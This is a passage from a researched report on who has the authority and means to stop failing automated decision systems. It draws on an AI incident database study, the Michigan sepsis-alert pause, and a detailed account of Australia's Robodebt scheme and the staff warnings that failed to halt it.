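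Trading firms also bear much of the cost of their own errors. Knight suffered the largest known loss from its mistake, though the mistake also affected other traders, and the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's orders dominated trading in them. By contrast, an agency may save money when its benefits system wrongly refuses claims, and the claimants who lose that money have no access to the stop function.

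These differences explain the five-second alerts and automatic limits, which would make little sense for many decision systems, but not why so few other rules require an organisation to choose who can stop a system, keep that person reachable and decide who may restart it. A benefits agency, for example, could test once a year whether a manager who learns of a serious fault on a Friday evening can reach someone with the authority and technical access to suspend the system before the next batch of decisions goes out.

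## Who has actually stopped automated systems?

Most rules do not specify who inside an organisation can stop a failing system. In most documented cases, senior management, a regulator or a court decided to stop it. Frontline staff rarely appear in the records, perhaps because they seldom bring about a stop, or because the people who compile the records do not look for their part in it.

### What stopped 241 AI systems

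Perez surveyed legal instruments and also studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each coded the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. The first step removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

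In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The table shows what stopped it in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | What this covers |
|---|---|---|
| A private institution's decision | 76 | For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after it posted racist messages |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 | For example, California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021 |
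| A court order | 41 | For example, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
| An infrastructure cut-off | 34 | A platform or cloud provider cuts off the system |
| A technical stop | 32 | A safeguard inside the system halts it in real time |

Technical stops, the closest to a kill switch, were the least common at 13%, and institutions were responsible for the other 87%. One of the largest administrative stops was the US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It let the aircraft fly again only after specifying the corrections each one needed.

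These categories describe how a system was stopped, not who first noticed the problem. If a private hospital turns off a tool because a nurse complained, or a company does so because of a newspaper story, both count as private decisions. When a public agency suspends its own tool, the case could arguably belong in either of the first two rows.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete, but does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Treating the two cases differently is hard to justify, since both decisions came after the harm.

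It can also be hard to tell who stopped a system. Perez counts a ruling on Australia's Robodebt scheme as a court-ordered stop, although the government had already stopped raising debts by the disputed method.

### How reliable are these figures?

The two models agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in only 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible.

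Even these rates are partly due to chance. If most incidents involve no stop, two coders who often answer "no stop" will frequently agree without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. On what stopped the system, the models agreed in 80% of cases and kappa was 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed in about 63% by chance. Their agreement was therefore a little under halfway between chance and perfect. For feasibility, kappa was only 0.32.

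Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed before they were applied to the whole dataset, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved autonomous systems or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The 24 were chosen for their difficulty, so the overall error rate is probably lower, but the five changes show that two models can make the same mistake.

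These problems do little to weaken the finding that most systems kept running. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share of systems that were not stopped from 80% to about 86%.

Reporting bias is a more serious limitation, because the database contains only publicly reported incidents. Suppose 1,000 systems develop faults, and staff quietly stop 400 of them before they do much harm. If 5% of the stops and 50% of the failures to stop become public, the database will contain 20 stops and 300 failures to stop. Stops will then make up about 6% of the recorded incidents, although staff stopped 40% of the faulty systems.

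Perez acknowledges that successful stops are less likely to enter the database. The database includes near harms but doesn't label them consistently, so nobody can count them. It also over-represents recent and highly visible incidents such as deepfakes. The 80% figure therefore describes only reported incidents, and the true rate for automated decision systems could be much lower or higher.

### Was authority or technology missing?

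Perez also asked whether someone could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where it was not stopped. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was lacking in 506 and technology in 126.

COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, is Perez's main example of missing authority. US courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions despite documented inaccuracy and racial disparities. The courts that heard challenges to it did not halt it, and no other institution had a process for suspending it. But a court system could presumably have stopped using the tool, so another researcher might put this case among the 340 where a stop was available. The two models often classified such cases differently.

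The result also depends on how Perez treats AI-generated content. When a deepfake or other fabricated material spread through online platforms, Perez coded the gap as legal because victims mainly lacked a remedy that worked across borders. But platforms also have no reliable way to screen out such content before publication, so one could reasonably call many of these gaps technical.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
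|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

If all 236 informational cases moved to the technology column, authority would be missing in 43% of the 632 cases instead of 80%. This is a severe test because some of the 236 probably don't involve generated content. But the economic and societal rows also contain some content cases, such as financial harm from fabricated media.

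The most relevant cases for frontline reviewers involve systems that assist a human decision. Authority was missing in 34 of these 59 cases (58%). The sample is small, and Perez considers the classification of autonomy the least reliable part of the coding. Missing authority still looks like a common problem for these systems, but the headline figure of 80% is probably too high for them.

"Authority" here also covers both an institution's own power to stop a system and the power of a court or regulator to force an unwilling organisation to stop it. Not all of the 506 cases, therefore, involve an employee who saw a fault and lacked permission to act.

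### Sixty-one cancelled public systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues studied systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports, official documents and organisations' websites in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They did most of this research in 2020, so the study describes an earlier generation of technology. They found 61 cases, 33 of them in North America, and studied 12 in more depth, with 23 interviews in total.

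Of the 61 systems, 31 were in use when the government stopped them, and these are more informative about who can stop a running system. Three others were still in development, nine had finished a pilot or test, and the remaining 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition.

Of those 31 cancellations, 17 involved critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge. At least four involved both, because the two counts add up to 35. All 17 could be among the 18, so as many as 13 systems may have been stopped without either kind of pressure.

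Michigan's unemployment agency introduced an automated system in 2013 that reportedly made 40,000 false accusations of fraud within two years. The agency stopped using it for automated fraud assessments in September 2015, apparently because of a lawsuit and federal pressure. Michigan's health department lost a separate case over software that had wrongly disqualified more than 19,000 people from food assistance by matching them with outstanding arrest warrants. A court barred the department from disqualifying people by computer matching without an individual assessment.

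The UK Home Office decided in 2020 to scrap a tool that ranked visa applications, after campaigners had condemned the tool as racist. In October 2026 it faced a call to suspend the tools it uses in asylum cases. Such a call can make a tool harder to defend, but the department decides whether to keep using it unless a court or Parliament intervenes.

Like Perez's study, this one is limited by its reliance on public information. The Los Angeles Police Department suspended a predictive policing programme called LASER in August 2018, but did not disclose this until the following spring, when an inspector general's audit was drawing attention to it. If an agency suspended a less controversial tool after a complaint from its own staff, researchers might never find out.

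### Are staff concerns hidden under "effectiveness"?

Redden and colleagues sorted the reasons for the 61 decisions into ten categories, often assigning several to the same system. The most common was a government agency's concern about effectiveness (31 decisions), followed by criticism from civil society (26), media investigations (24) and legal action (19). None of the ten categories covers concerns raised by frontline staff.

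Workers appear in some individual cases. Teachers and their union in Houston sued over software that rated teachers' performance, and the school district later abandoned it. The software company Chef decided not to renew its contracts with US immigration agencies after protests by its employees and others. But the teachers were the people the software assessed and Chef's employees worked for the supplier, so neither group was reviewing the system's outputs.

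If a reviewer complains that a tool produces too many false alarms and a director then cancels it, the official reason may well be that the tool was ineffective. That category could therefore include many cancellations that followed staff warnings. Illinois offers a way to test this.

#### The Illinois child-protection tool

In 2015 the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services introduced Rapid Safety Feedback, which scored children's risk of death or serious injury after an abuse allegation. Its main developer was the nonprofit Eckerd Connects. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes a Chicago Tribune report that George Sheldon, the department's director at the time, had worked closely with the nonprofit in Florida and gave it a $375,000 contract.

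A later director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme in December 2017, explaining that it "didn’t seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017). According to Gizmodo, the tool gave 4,100 children a 90% probability of death or serious injury within two years, and gave 369 a 100% probability. Taken literally, the 90% scores alone would mean about 3,700 deaths or serious injuries. Yet the tool did not flag two children under the age of two who died after multiple abuse allegations.

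The developer, Eckerd Connects, disputed this interpretation in its *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, blaming errors in the data the department supplied. It added that the scores showed how closely a child's case matched past cases, and that it had corrected confusing wording on the department's portal.

Redden and colleagues list another reason for the cancellation: the tool predicted harm so often that it overloaded caseworkers with new cases. Its errors therefore affected staff, and their workload may have influenced the decision, but this does not show that caseworkers warned anyone or that Walker acted on a warning. Walker publicly attributed the cancellation to the deaths the tool had missed, and newspaper reporters were also investigating the tool.

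Caseworkers may not have been well placed to judge the scores. Eckerd recommended that specialists trained on the model use the scores and then review cases with frontline staff. A caseworker could have noticed the extra work without seeing the score that caused it. The Illinois case is consistent with a hidden staff warning but is not good evidence of one.

#### A patient monitor in California

In 2023, UC Davis Health in California began piloting BioButton, a chest sensor that continuously tracks vital signs and alerts nurses to changes. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) reports that Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, had requested a formal discussion with management before the rollout, as the union's contract allowed. Nurses wanted to know how quickly they had to respond to alerts and whether the sensor worked on different body types.

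Once the device was in use, Beebe found the alerts vague and often followed ones that led nowhere. Beebe says nurses noticed deterioration in very sick patients much faster than the device did. The hospital stopped using it after about a year because, it says, the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

Redden and colleagues would presumably have recorded this as a decision about effectiveness, so the nurses' concerns would not have appeared in the totals. Even here, it is uncertain how much those concerns influenced the hospital, which may have reached the same conclusion from the pilot's results alone.

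### When the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts

Some organisations have suspended their own systems without an outside order, as Australia's employment department did in 2024 and 2025. The earliest known warning came from outside lawyers in the Australian case and from front-line staff at the University of Michigan's hospital.

The hospital ran the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI system that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model scores a patient's risk over the next six hours from 0 to 100 (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). A score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

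In spring 2020, as COVID-19 patients arrived, nurses at one hospital reported a rise in alerts that felt "untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to the hospital's committee for governing clinical AI. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and one of the researchers, headed it.

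#### How the alerts had changed

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later examined whether alert volumes matched the nurses' reports. They combined data from the University of Michigan and three other health systems, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week relative to each health system's first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
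|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of alerts rose 43% from three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell 35%. A patient was therefore more than twice as likely to trigger an alert on a given day.

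The total number of alerts hardly changed at first, because hospitals were cancelling planned operations and had fewer patients. Anyone who monitored only the total would have seen a slight fall in the week after the first case, even though the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise. Nurses caring for those patients could notice the change directly, although they could not have known its size across the hospital.

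These figures combine all 24 hospitals, so they do not show exactly how much alerts rose at the University of Michigan. But the researchers also examined individual hospitals and found that the university's pause coincided with the increase.

#### Were the alerts wrong?

The hospital acted without fully investigating the model's accuracy, and later accounts differ about what had gone wrong. Finlayson and colleagues describe the alerts as spurious and blame dataset shift, which occurs when a model performs worse because current patients differ from those in its development data. COVID-19 also causes fever, so a fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as reliably as before.

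Wong and colleagues, who include Singh, are more cautious. They did not measure accuracy, and they note that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct. Even correct alerts can be harmful if nurses receive more than they can handle, or if the usual response to sepsis is unsuitable for COVID-19.

The committee could therefore justify a pause on the grounds that the alerts had become too disruptive to be useful, without deciding whether the model had a systematic error. An agency could similarly pause a tool that flagged more benefit claims than staff could properly review.

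#### Why the stop was possible

The nurses reported a problem to an organisation that already had a doctor-led committee responsible for clinical AI. They did not stop the model themselves. Finlayson and colleagues recommend the same division of work elsewhere, with frontline staff flagging models that behave strangely and a governance committee that investigates and can temporarily turn them off.

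The pause was also relatively easy to carry out. The alerts supplemented the care nurses and doctors already provided, so the hospital did not need a new process for each patient. There is no mention of a replacement tool in these accounts, and staff presumably relied on their usual ways of recognising sepsis. The hospital still took a risk, because without the alerts staff might have noticed some cases later.

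It is unclear when the hospital restarted the alerts, or on what evidence. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" the model, which sounds permanent, while Wong and colleagues call the stop a pause. In Piatek's article about the later study, Singh describes the hospital's alert threshold in the present tense, so the alerts had probably resumed by then.

Similar complaints do not always get a system stopped. Scientific American reports that Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser Permanente says it tests its AI monitoring tools rigorously and monitors them continuously, and that care teams make the decisions.

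In another case from the same article, Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, refused to give a dialysis patient intravenous fluids after a sepsis alert, because the fluids could have ended up in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a different treatment. Hart's refusal led the doctor to override the alert for one patient, but it did not suspend the system.

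## Why did staff warnings not stop Australia's Robodebt scheme?

Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme began warning in early 2016 that its method was creating debts people did not owe, but the government kept using it until November 2019. By contrast, when nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained about sepsis alerts, a committee with the power to pause the alerts did so within weeks.

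Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran it through Centrelink, its payments service, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and law. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 and counts four successive programmes, beginning with a manual one. The second and best known was the Online Compliance Intervention.

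### How income averaging created debts

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office could tell DHS only what they had earned in a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how DHS bridged the gap:

1. DHS took the person's annual employment income from tax office data.
2. It spread this income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
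3. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had reported correctly.
5. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other 13. They correctly report no earnings while on benefits.

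| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefits claimed | No | Yes |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Inferred undeclared earnings per fortnight | None | A$1,000 |

The system calculates A$13,000 of undeclared income, although the person hid nothing. The debt is smaller because earnings reduce a benefit only gradually. If a hypothetical benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, averaged earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it to A$50. The supposed overpayment is then A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total.

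More generally, if a person earns *s* dollars a fortnight for *w* fortnights and claims benefits for the rest of the year, the false undeclared income is *s* × *w* × (26 − *w*) / 26. This is zero only for someone who works all year or not at all, and largest when *w* is 13, as in the example. A person who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 20 fortnights and claimed benefits for six would appear to have failed to declare about A$9,200.

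Averaging therefore failed for the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The expert who analysed averaging for the public inquiry points out on Austaxpolicy that many recipients do not work standard full-time hours. Students have an extra problem because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

Before Robodebt, DHS had used averaging only sparingly. According to The Canberra Times, DHS had directed staff to check discrepancies between tax data and declared income. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held in 2010 or 2011.

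Robodebt's fault was a wrong rule, not a raised error rate, so a single file containing payslips was enough to reveal it.

### Legal objections before the launch

Officials at the Department of Social Services (DSS) identified the problem before the scheme existed. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists their warnings. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director, wrote that averaging income did not accord with legislation, which required the Department of Human Services (DHS) to assess earnings by the fortnight. In January 2015 two more senior officials also objected. Murray Kimber said the plan would need a change in the law, and Andrew Whitecross told DHS that DSS did not support it.

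These officials could withhold their department's support, but ministers decided whether the scheme went ahead. The political climate favoured the scheme. In the same month, the new social services minister, Scott Morrison, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", as quoted by the Australian law blog barnoldlaw (2023).

On 25 March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the proposal, one of 51 in a package from the social services portfolio. The submission mentioned neither averaging nor the legal objection to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while the departments were preparing the submission. The ministers who could have stopped the scheme most easily therefore approved it without seeing the main reason to stop it.

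### Colleen Taylor's emails of 2016

Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer in Queensland who examined individual cases. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and to the Compliance Help Desk, which advised staff, that using averaged income would create debts where none existed. Macdonald quotes her statement that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act".

Taylor knew this from the files but, by her account, was told to ignore evidence that a person owed nothing. She therefore could not properly override the result even for the person whose file she had open, let alone suspend the method for everyone else.

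Her supervisor and the help desk presumably had no power to change the calculation either. They could have passed her concern to someone who had that power, but DHS kept averaging incomes and expanded the scheme during 2016.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Day 19* (2022), a list of exhibits from one day of the inquiry, includes a set of Taylor's emails from January 2016 and a reply to an update from the national manager. Taylor evidently did not stop after one complaint to her immediate superiors.

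### What other frontline staff reported

Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, says she objected because casual workers earn different amounts each fortnight. *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment* (Neilson, 2026) reports her allegation that around mid-2016 a team leader gave her the choice of carrying on with the work, asking for a transfer, or finding a job outside the public service.

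If Blake's allegation is accurate, she could leave the work to others but had no power to stop it. She made it in a lawsuit against the government over her treatment, and the government denies having received her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness.

Blake testified at the public inquiry in January 2023 that she and her colleagues "were instructed to do the job and just get it done", without regard for accuracy. Macdonald notes that other public servants told the inquiry anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some had left the public service. Melissa Donnelly, national secretary of their union, told The Canberra Times that many members had warned supervisors and senior leaders. She said some faced threats when they did so.

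These accounts come from people who had reason to criticise management, and some of them spoke years later. But Taylor's emails were written at the time, and they support the main point that frontline staff recognised the fault early and told their superiors.

A welfare rights service that represented a disability pensioner with an acquired brain injury used the case to show that staff could not override the automated process. barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces evidence about the case that was given to a Senate committee.

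### What changed during the pause of January 2017

By the end of 2016, newspapers, recipients and lawyers were publicly criticising the online programme. The tax office also wrote to DHS in December with concerns about the use of its data. DHS paused the programme in January 2017.

The pause shows that DHS could stop the system when it chose to. But according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS paused it to fix problems with some recipients' experience of the rollout. DHS worked on how people dealt with the programme and left the averaging rule in place.

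Several outside bodies helped or checked parts of the scheme. The government's Digital Transformation Agency expected four weeks to review progress but was given four days. The agency warned DHS not to present its involvement as an endorsement of any changes to the user experience. DHS also hired the consulting firm PwC to help with operational problems.

In February Data61, a unit of the national science agency, began studying how accurate the tax office's data was. Its report was of limited use because the data supplied for the study contained an accidental error. Even a perfect study of this kind could have missed the main fault. In the worked example, the tax office's figure of A$26,000 is correct, and the error arises only when DHS divides it by 26.

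Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that by this point it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. She wrote that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it, in a passage quoted by WSWS (2023), a socialist news site. Instead, ministers defended the scheme and maintained that the system had not changed.

### Taylor's message to the head of the department

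On 25 January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (most senior official) of DHS, assured staff in a message that there had "been no changes to how we assess income or calculate and recover debt". Taylor knew from her own work that this was wrong.

In February she replied directly to Campbell in an email with the subject line "Respectful correction". She described herself as a loyal employee who had only raised concerns internally, and told Campbell that others were misleading her. She explained that the way compliance staff assessed income and calculated debts had changed dramatically over the previous 18 months.

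This warning went to Campbell, who ran the department that had just paused the programme. She could have kept it paused while someone checked Taylor's description against a few files.

Senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions, but the meeting did not lead DHS to abandon averaging. Taylor retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt hero awarded King's Birthday honour* quotes Holmes's later judgement: "The shame is that people of her calibre were not listened to."

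It is harder to establish why senior officials did not act. At the public inquiry, the lawyer questioning Campbell suggested that she had not been concerned whether averaging produced faulty debts. He claimed officials cared more about getting recipients to engage with the system, according to InQueensland's *Robodebt bureaucrats not troubled by accuracy doubts raised over welfare debts* (2022). On that view, a wrong debt notice still served a purpose if it made someone log in and supply payslips. This was the lawyer's interpretation of her evidence, but it would explain why an email about wrong debts had so little effect.

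The Australian Public Service Commission investigated Campbell's conduct after the inquiry and found that she had allowed a culture that prevented staff from raising concerns. *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reports further findings that she did not seek legal advice or respond adequately to whistleblower complaints and public criticism.

### How an official misled the Ombudsman

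The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies and can recommend changes, but cannot order an agency to stop a programme. In January 2017 Louise Macleod, a director in the office, proposed investigating Robodebt based on press coverage and reports from outside groups.

The Ombudsman's staff needed to know whether averaging was legal, and DSS had in its files a 2014 warning from its own lawyers that using averaged income to calculate benefits might be inconsistent with the law. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had also raised concerns about the method in January 2015.

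The public inquiry found that Wilson did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. DSS later supplied it along with advice from 2017 that the inquiry found was incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. In an accompanying explanation, DSS falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that DHS had since changed how it would use averaging.

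Jason McNamara, a senior DHS official, readily admitted at the inquiry that he had tried to influence the Ombudsman when the office asked for feedback on its report. A colleague had described the request in an email as "a great opportunity", according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022).

In April 2017 a report by the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with legislation and policy. The minister responsible for DHS, Alan Tudge, used the report to defend the scheme. DHS could now tell anyone who questioned the scheme's legality, including its own staff, that an independent office had investigated and found no breach.

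The Ombudsman might have reached a different conclusion if it had received honest answers, but by the end of the investigation the office had the 2014 advice and could have questioned the explanation that came with it.

### The tax office's request and the restart

The tax office had more practical power than a compliance officer because the scheme depended on its data. In July 2017 Tyson Fawcett, a director there, asked DHS for an assurance about how it was using the data and for an urgent discussion by the following week. If DHS did not provide these, he asked it to "cease and desist" until it had given the assurance.

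InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reports that DHS insisted on continuing. The tax office could presumably have stopped supplying data, unless its agreements with DHS or the law prevented this. The scheme continued to rely on tax data for more than two years, so Fawcett's request did not cut off the data for long, if at all.

In his email, he tried to suspend one input to the system, but he left the decision with the department he was trying to stop. The public inquiry later recommended getting legal advice on whether the data exchanges between the two bodies were lawful, and reviewing how they governed their joint programmes.

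Another warning came the same month. On 20 July, Peter Hanks, a barrister specialising in administrative law, argued at a conference that income averaging was unlawful. Maris Stipnieks, a DHS lawyer in the audience, sent Campbell a summary.

According to the Australian Public Service Commission, Campbell caused averaging to resume in August 2017. By then she had received Taylor's email and the summary of Hanks's argument. The Ombudsman's favourable conclusion from April may have seemed to outweigh both, although Hanks had given a specific legal reason to doubt it. DHS could have asked for independent legal advice before the restart.

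### What the anti-corruption commission found in 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. A sealed chapter of its report referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigated them from April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. The investigators used thousands of documents and evidence from more than 40 witnesses.

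They found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- **Mark Withnell** intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 during preparation of the cabinet submission.
- **Serena Wilson** intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) words this finding as "misled or attempted to mislead", and includes her omission of the 2014 advice from the reply to the Ombudsman's first request.

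The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. They were Campbell; Morrison, who was prime minister when the scheme ended; DSS official Catherine Halbert; and DHS chief counsel Annette Musolino. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, Morrison did not realise that officials' advice was misleading, and the commission blamed this on failings in the departments.

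No prosecutions followed. The commission makes its findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the key admissions made in the investigation are also inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

The commission cleared the four but did not endorse how they had handled the scheme. It examined only certain events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and asked whether anyone's conduct met the legal definition of corruption. The Australian Public Service Commission instead applied the public service code of conduct, and in 2024 it found 97 breaches by 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and her successor, Renee Leon.

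The corruption findings show that officials concealed important information before Cabinet approved the scheme and before the Ombudsman found it lawful, which explains how those two safeguards failed. But Taylor's warning reached the head of the department in plain words, so deception does not explain why it did not stop the scheme.

### The litigation that ended averaging

In 2018 the secretary of DHS raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief counsel, but the practice continued until recipients took the government to court.

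Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. That March, a lawyer from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service, advised DHS that her case "does not appear to be hopeless". Holmes called this a roundabout way of saying it could succeed.

InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that DHS then dropped Masterton's debt, which avoided a ruling on averaging. In effect, overriding this one output kept the system running, and everyone else with an averaged debt remained in the same position.

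Deanna Amato, another recipient, had also sued. While her case was pending, the government asked the Solicitor-General, its senior barrister, whether averaging was lawful. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data "cannot, without more, support a conclusion" that someone had been overpaid. Mason had made essentially the same point in his email almost five years earlier.

Stuart Robert, who became the responsible minister in May 2019, told the public inquiry that his department had not given him the Australian Government Solicitor's advice when he took over. According to InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023), he also denied dismissing his secretary's advice that the scheme was illegal, and said he took it to Morrison "within two hours".

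On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared in Amato's case that the demand for payment was invalid. The practice had already ended by then, partly because the government risked losing the case.

The announcement stopped new debts but did not deal with the old ones. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the decision to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging came in 2020, the year the government agreed to settle a class action.

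### How many people and how much money

Official figures for the number of people affected differ. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) cites a minister's figure of 433,000 victims and reports that the government had recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the day of the report, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

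The figure of 381,000 covers only people who paid, while others received a demand and paid nothing. The gap between 433,000 and 500,000 is harder to explain, but the higher figure may include debts or people that the other count left out.

The Canberra Times puts the financial benefits to recipients at A$1.7 billion after the class action. That is more than the scheme had recovered, and it excludes the cost of running the scheme and of the inquiries that followed.

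Money is also a poor measure of the harm. Kathleen Madgwick told the public inquiry about her son Jarrad, who died by suicide in 2019, aged 22, after learning of a debt against him. She pointed out that an automatic system cannot detect that someone is vulnerable if nothing in their file shows it.

### Which question about stopping had no adequate answer

Two of Perez's four questions had clear enough answers. DHS could technically stop the system, as it showed in January 2017. The secretary and ministers could order a stop, and the secretary could also restart a paused programme.

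Nobody had settled in advance what evidence would justify suspending the scheme. The 2014 legal advice, the tax office's request and Hanks's argument each gave DHS or DSS a reason to suspend averaging while someone checked the law. But the scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General had advised against it and the government faced defeat in court. Natalie James later paused parts of the Targeted Compliance Framework because of "reasonable concerns", and by that standard DHS had grounds to keep averaging switched off in 2017.

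Compliance officers could see that a debt was false by comparing payslips with averaged income. But their managers treated their warnings as complaints about the work or suggestions to consider, and gave them less weight than assurances from people who had not examined the files.

In the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Holmes recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes and a constructive process for managers to review and respond to staff feedback. She also proposed that senior executives spend time in frontline roles and that officials have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. None of her 57 recommendations would give a named person the duty to suspend a system when staff report a fault like the one Taylor found.

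A manager could easily have tested Taylor's claim by taking ten files that contained payslips, calculating each person's debt from their actual fortnightly earnings, and comparing it with the debt that averaging produced.

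## How do warnings reach someone who can stop the system, and where do they stall?

A reviewer who cannot suspend a system has to warn someone who can. The warning can stall before it reaches that person, or it can reach them and still change nothing, as happened when one reached the head of the department that ran Robodebt. The Dutch childcare benefits affair and a software fault in Arizona's prisons show two other ways warnings can fail.

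### Seven routes for a warning

| Route | Who receives the warning | Can they suspend the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Line management | A team leader or supervisor | Rarely, but they can tell someone more senior |
| Technical fault report | A help desk, the IT department or the supplier | They may have the technical access, but usually need a manager's approval |
| Safety or compliance officer | A specialist outside the reviewer's team | Sometimes; many can only advise |
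| Oversight committee | The managers and experts responsible for the system | Yes, if its mandate includes suspension |
| Union or works council | Employee representatives | No, but they can negotiate or go to court |
| Regulator | An outside authority | Some can order a stop, while others can only recommend one |
| Protected disclosure | A designated person inside the organisation, or an outside authority | Usually not; they investigate, and the law protects the person who reported |

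A warning sent through line management can stall at any manager in the chain, because each one has to decide whether to pass it on. Suppose there are four managers between the reviewer and the person who can suspend the system, and each passes on 70% of the warnings they receive. Only 24% of warnings (0.7⁴) reach that person. Removing two of the managers would raise this to 49%. Keeping all four and also sending each warning through a second, independent chain of four would raise it only to 42%, so shortening the chain helps more than duplicating it.

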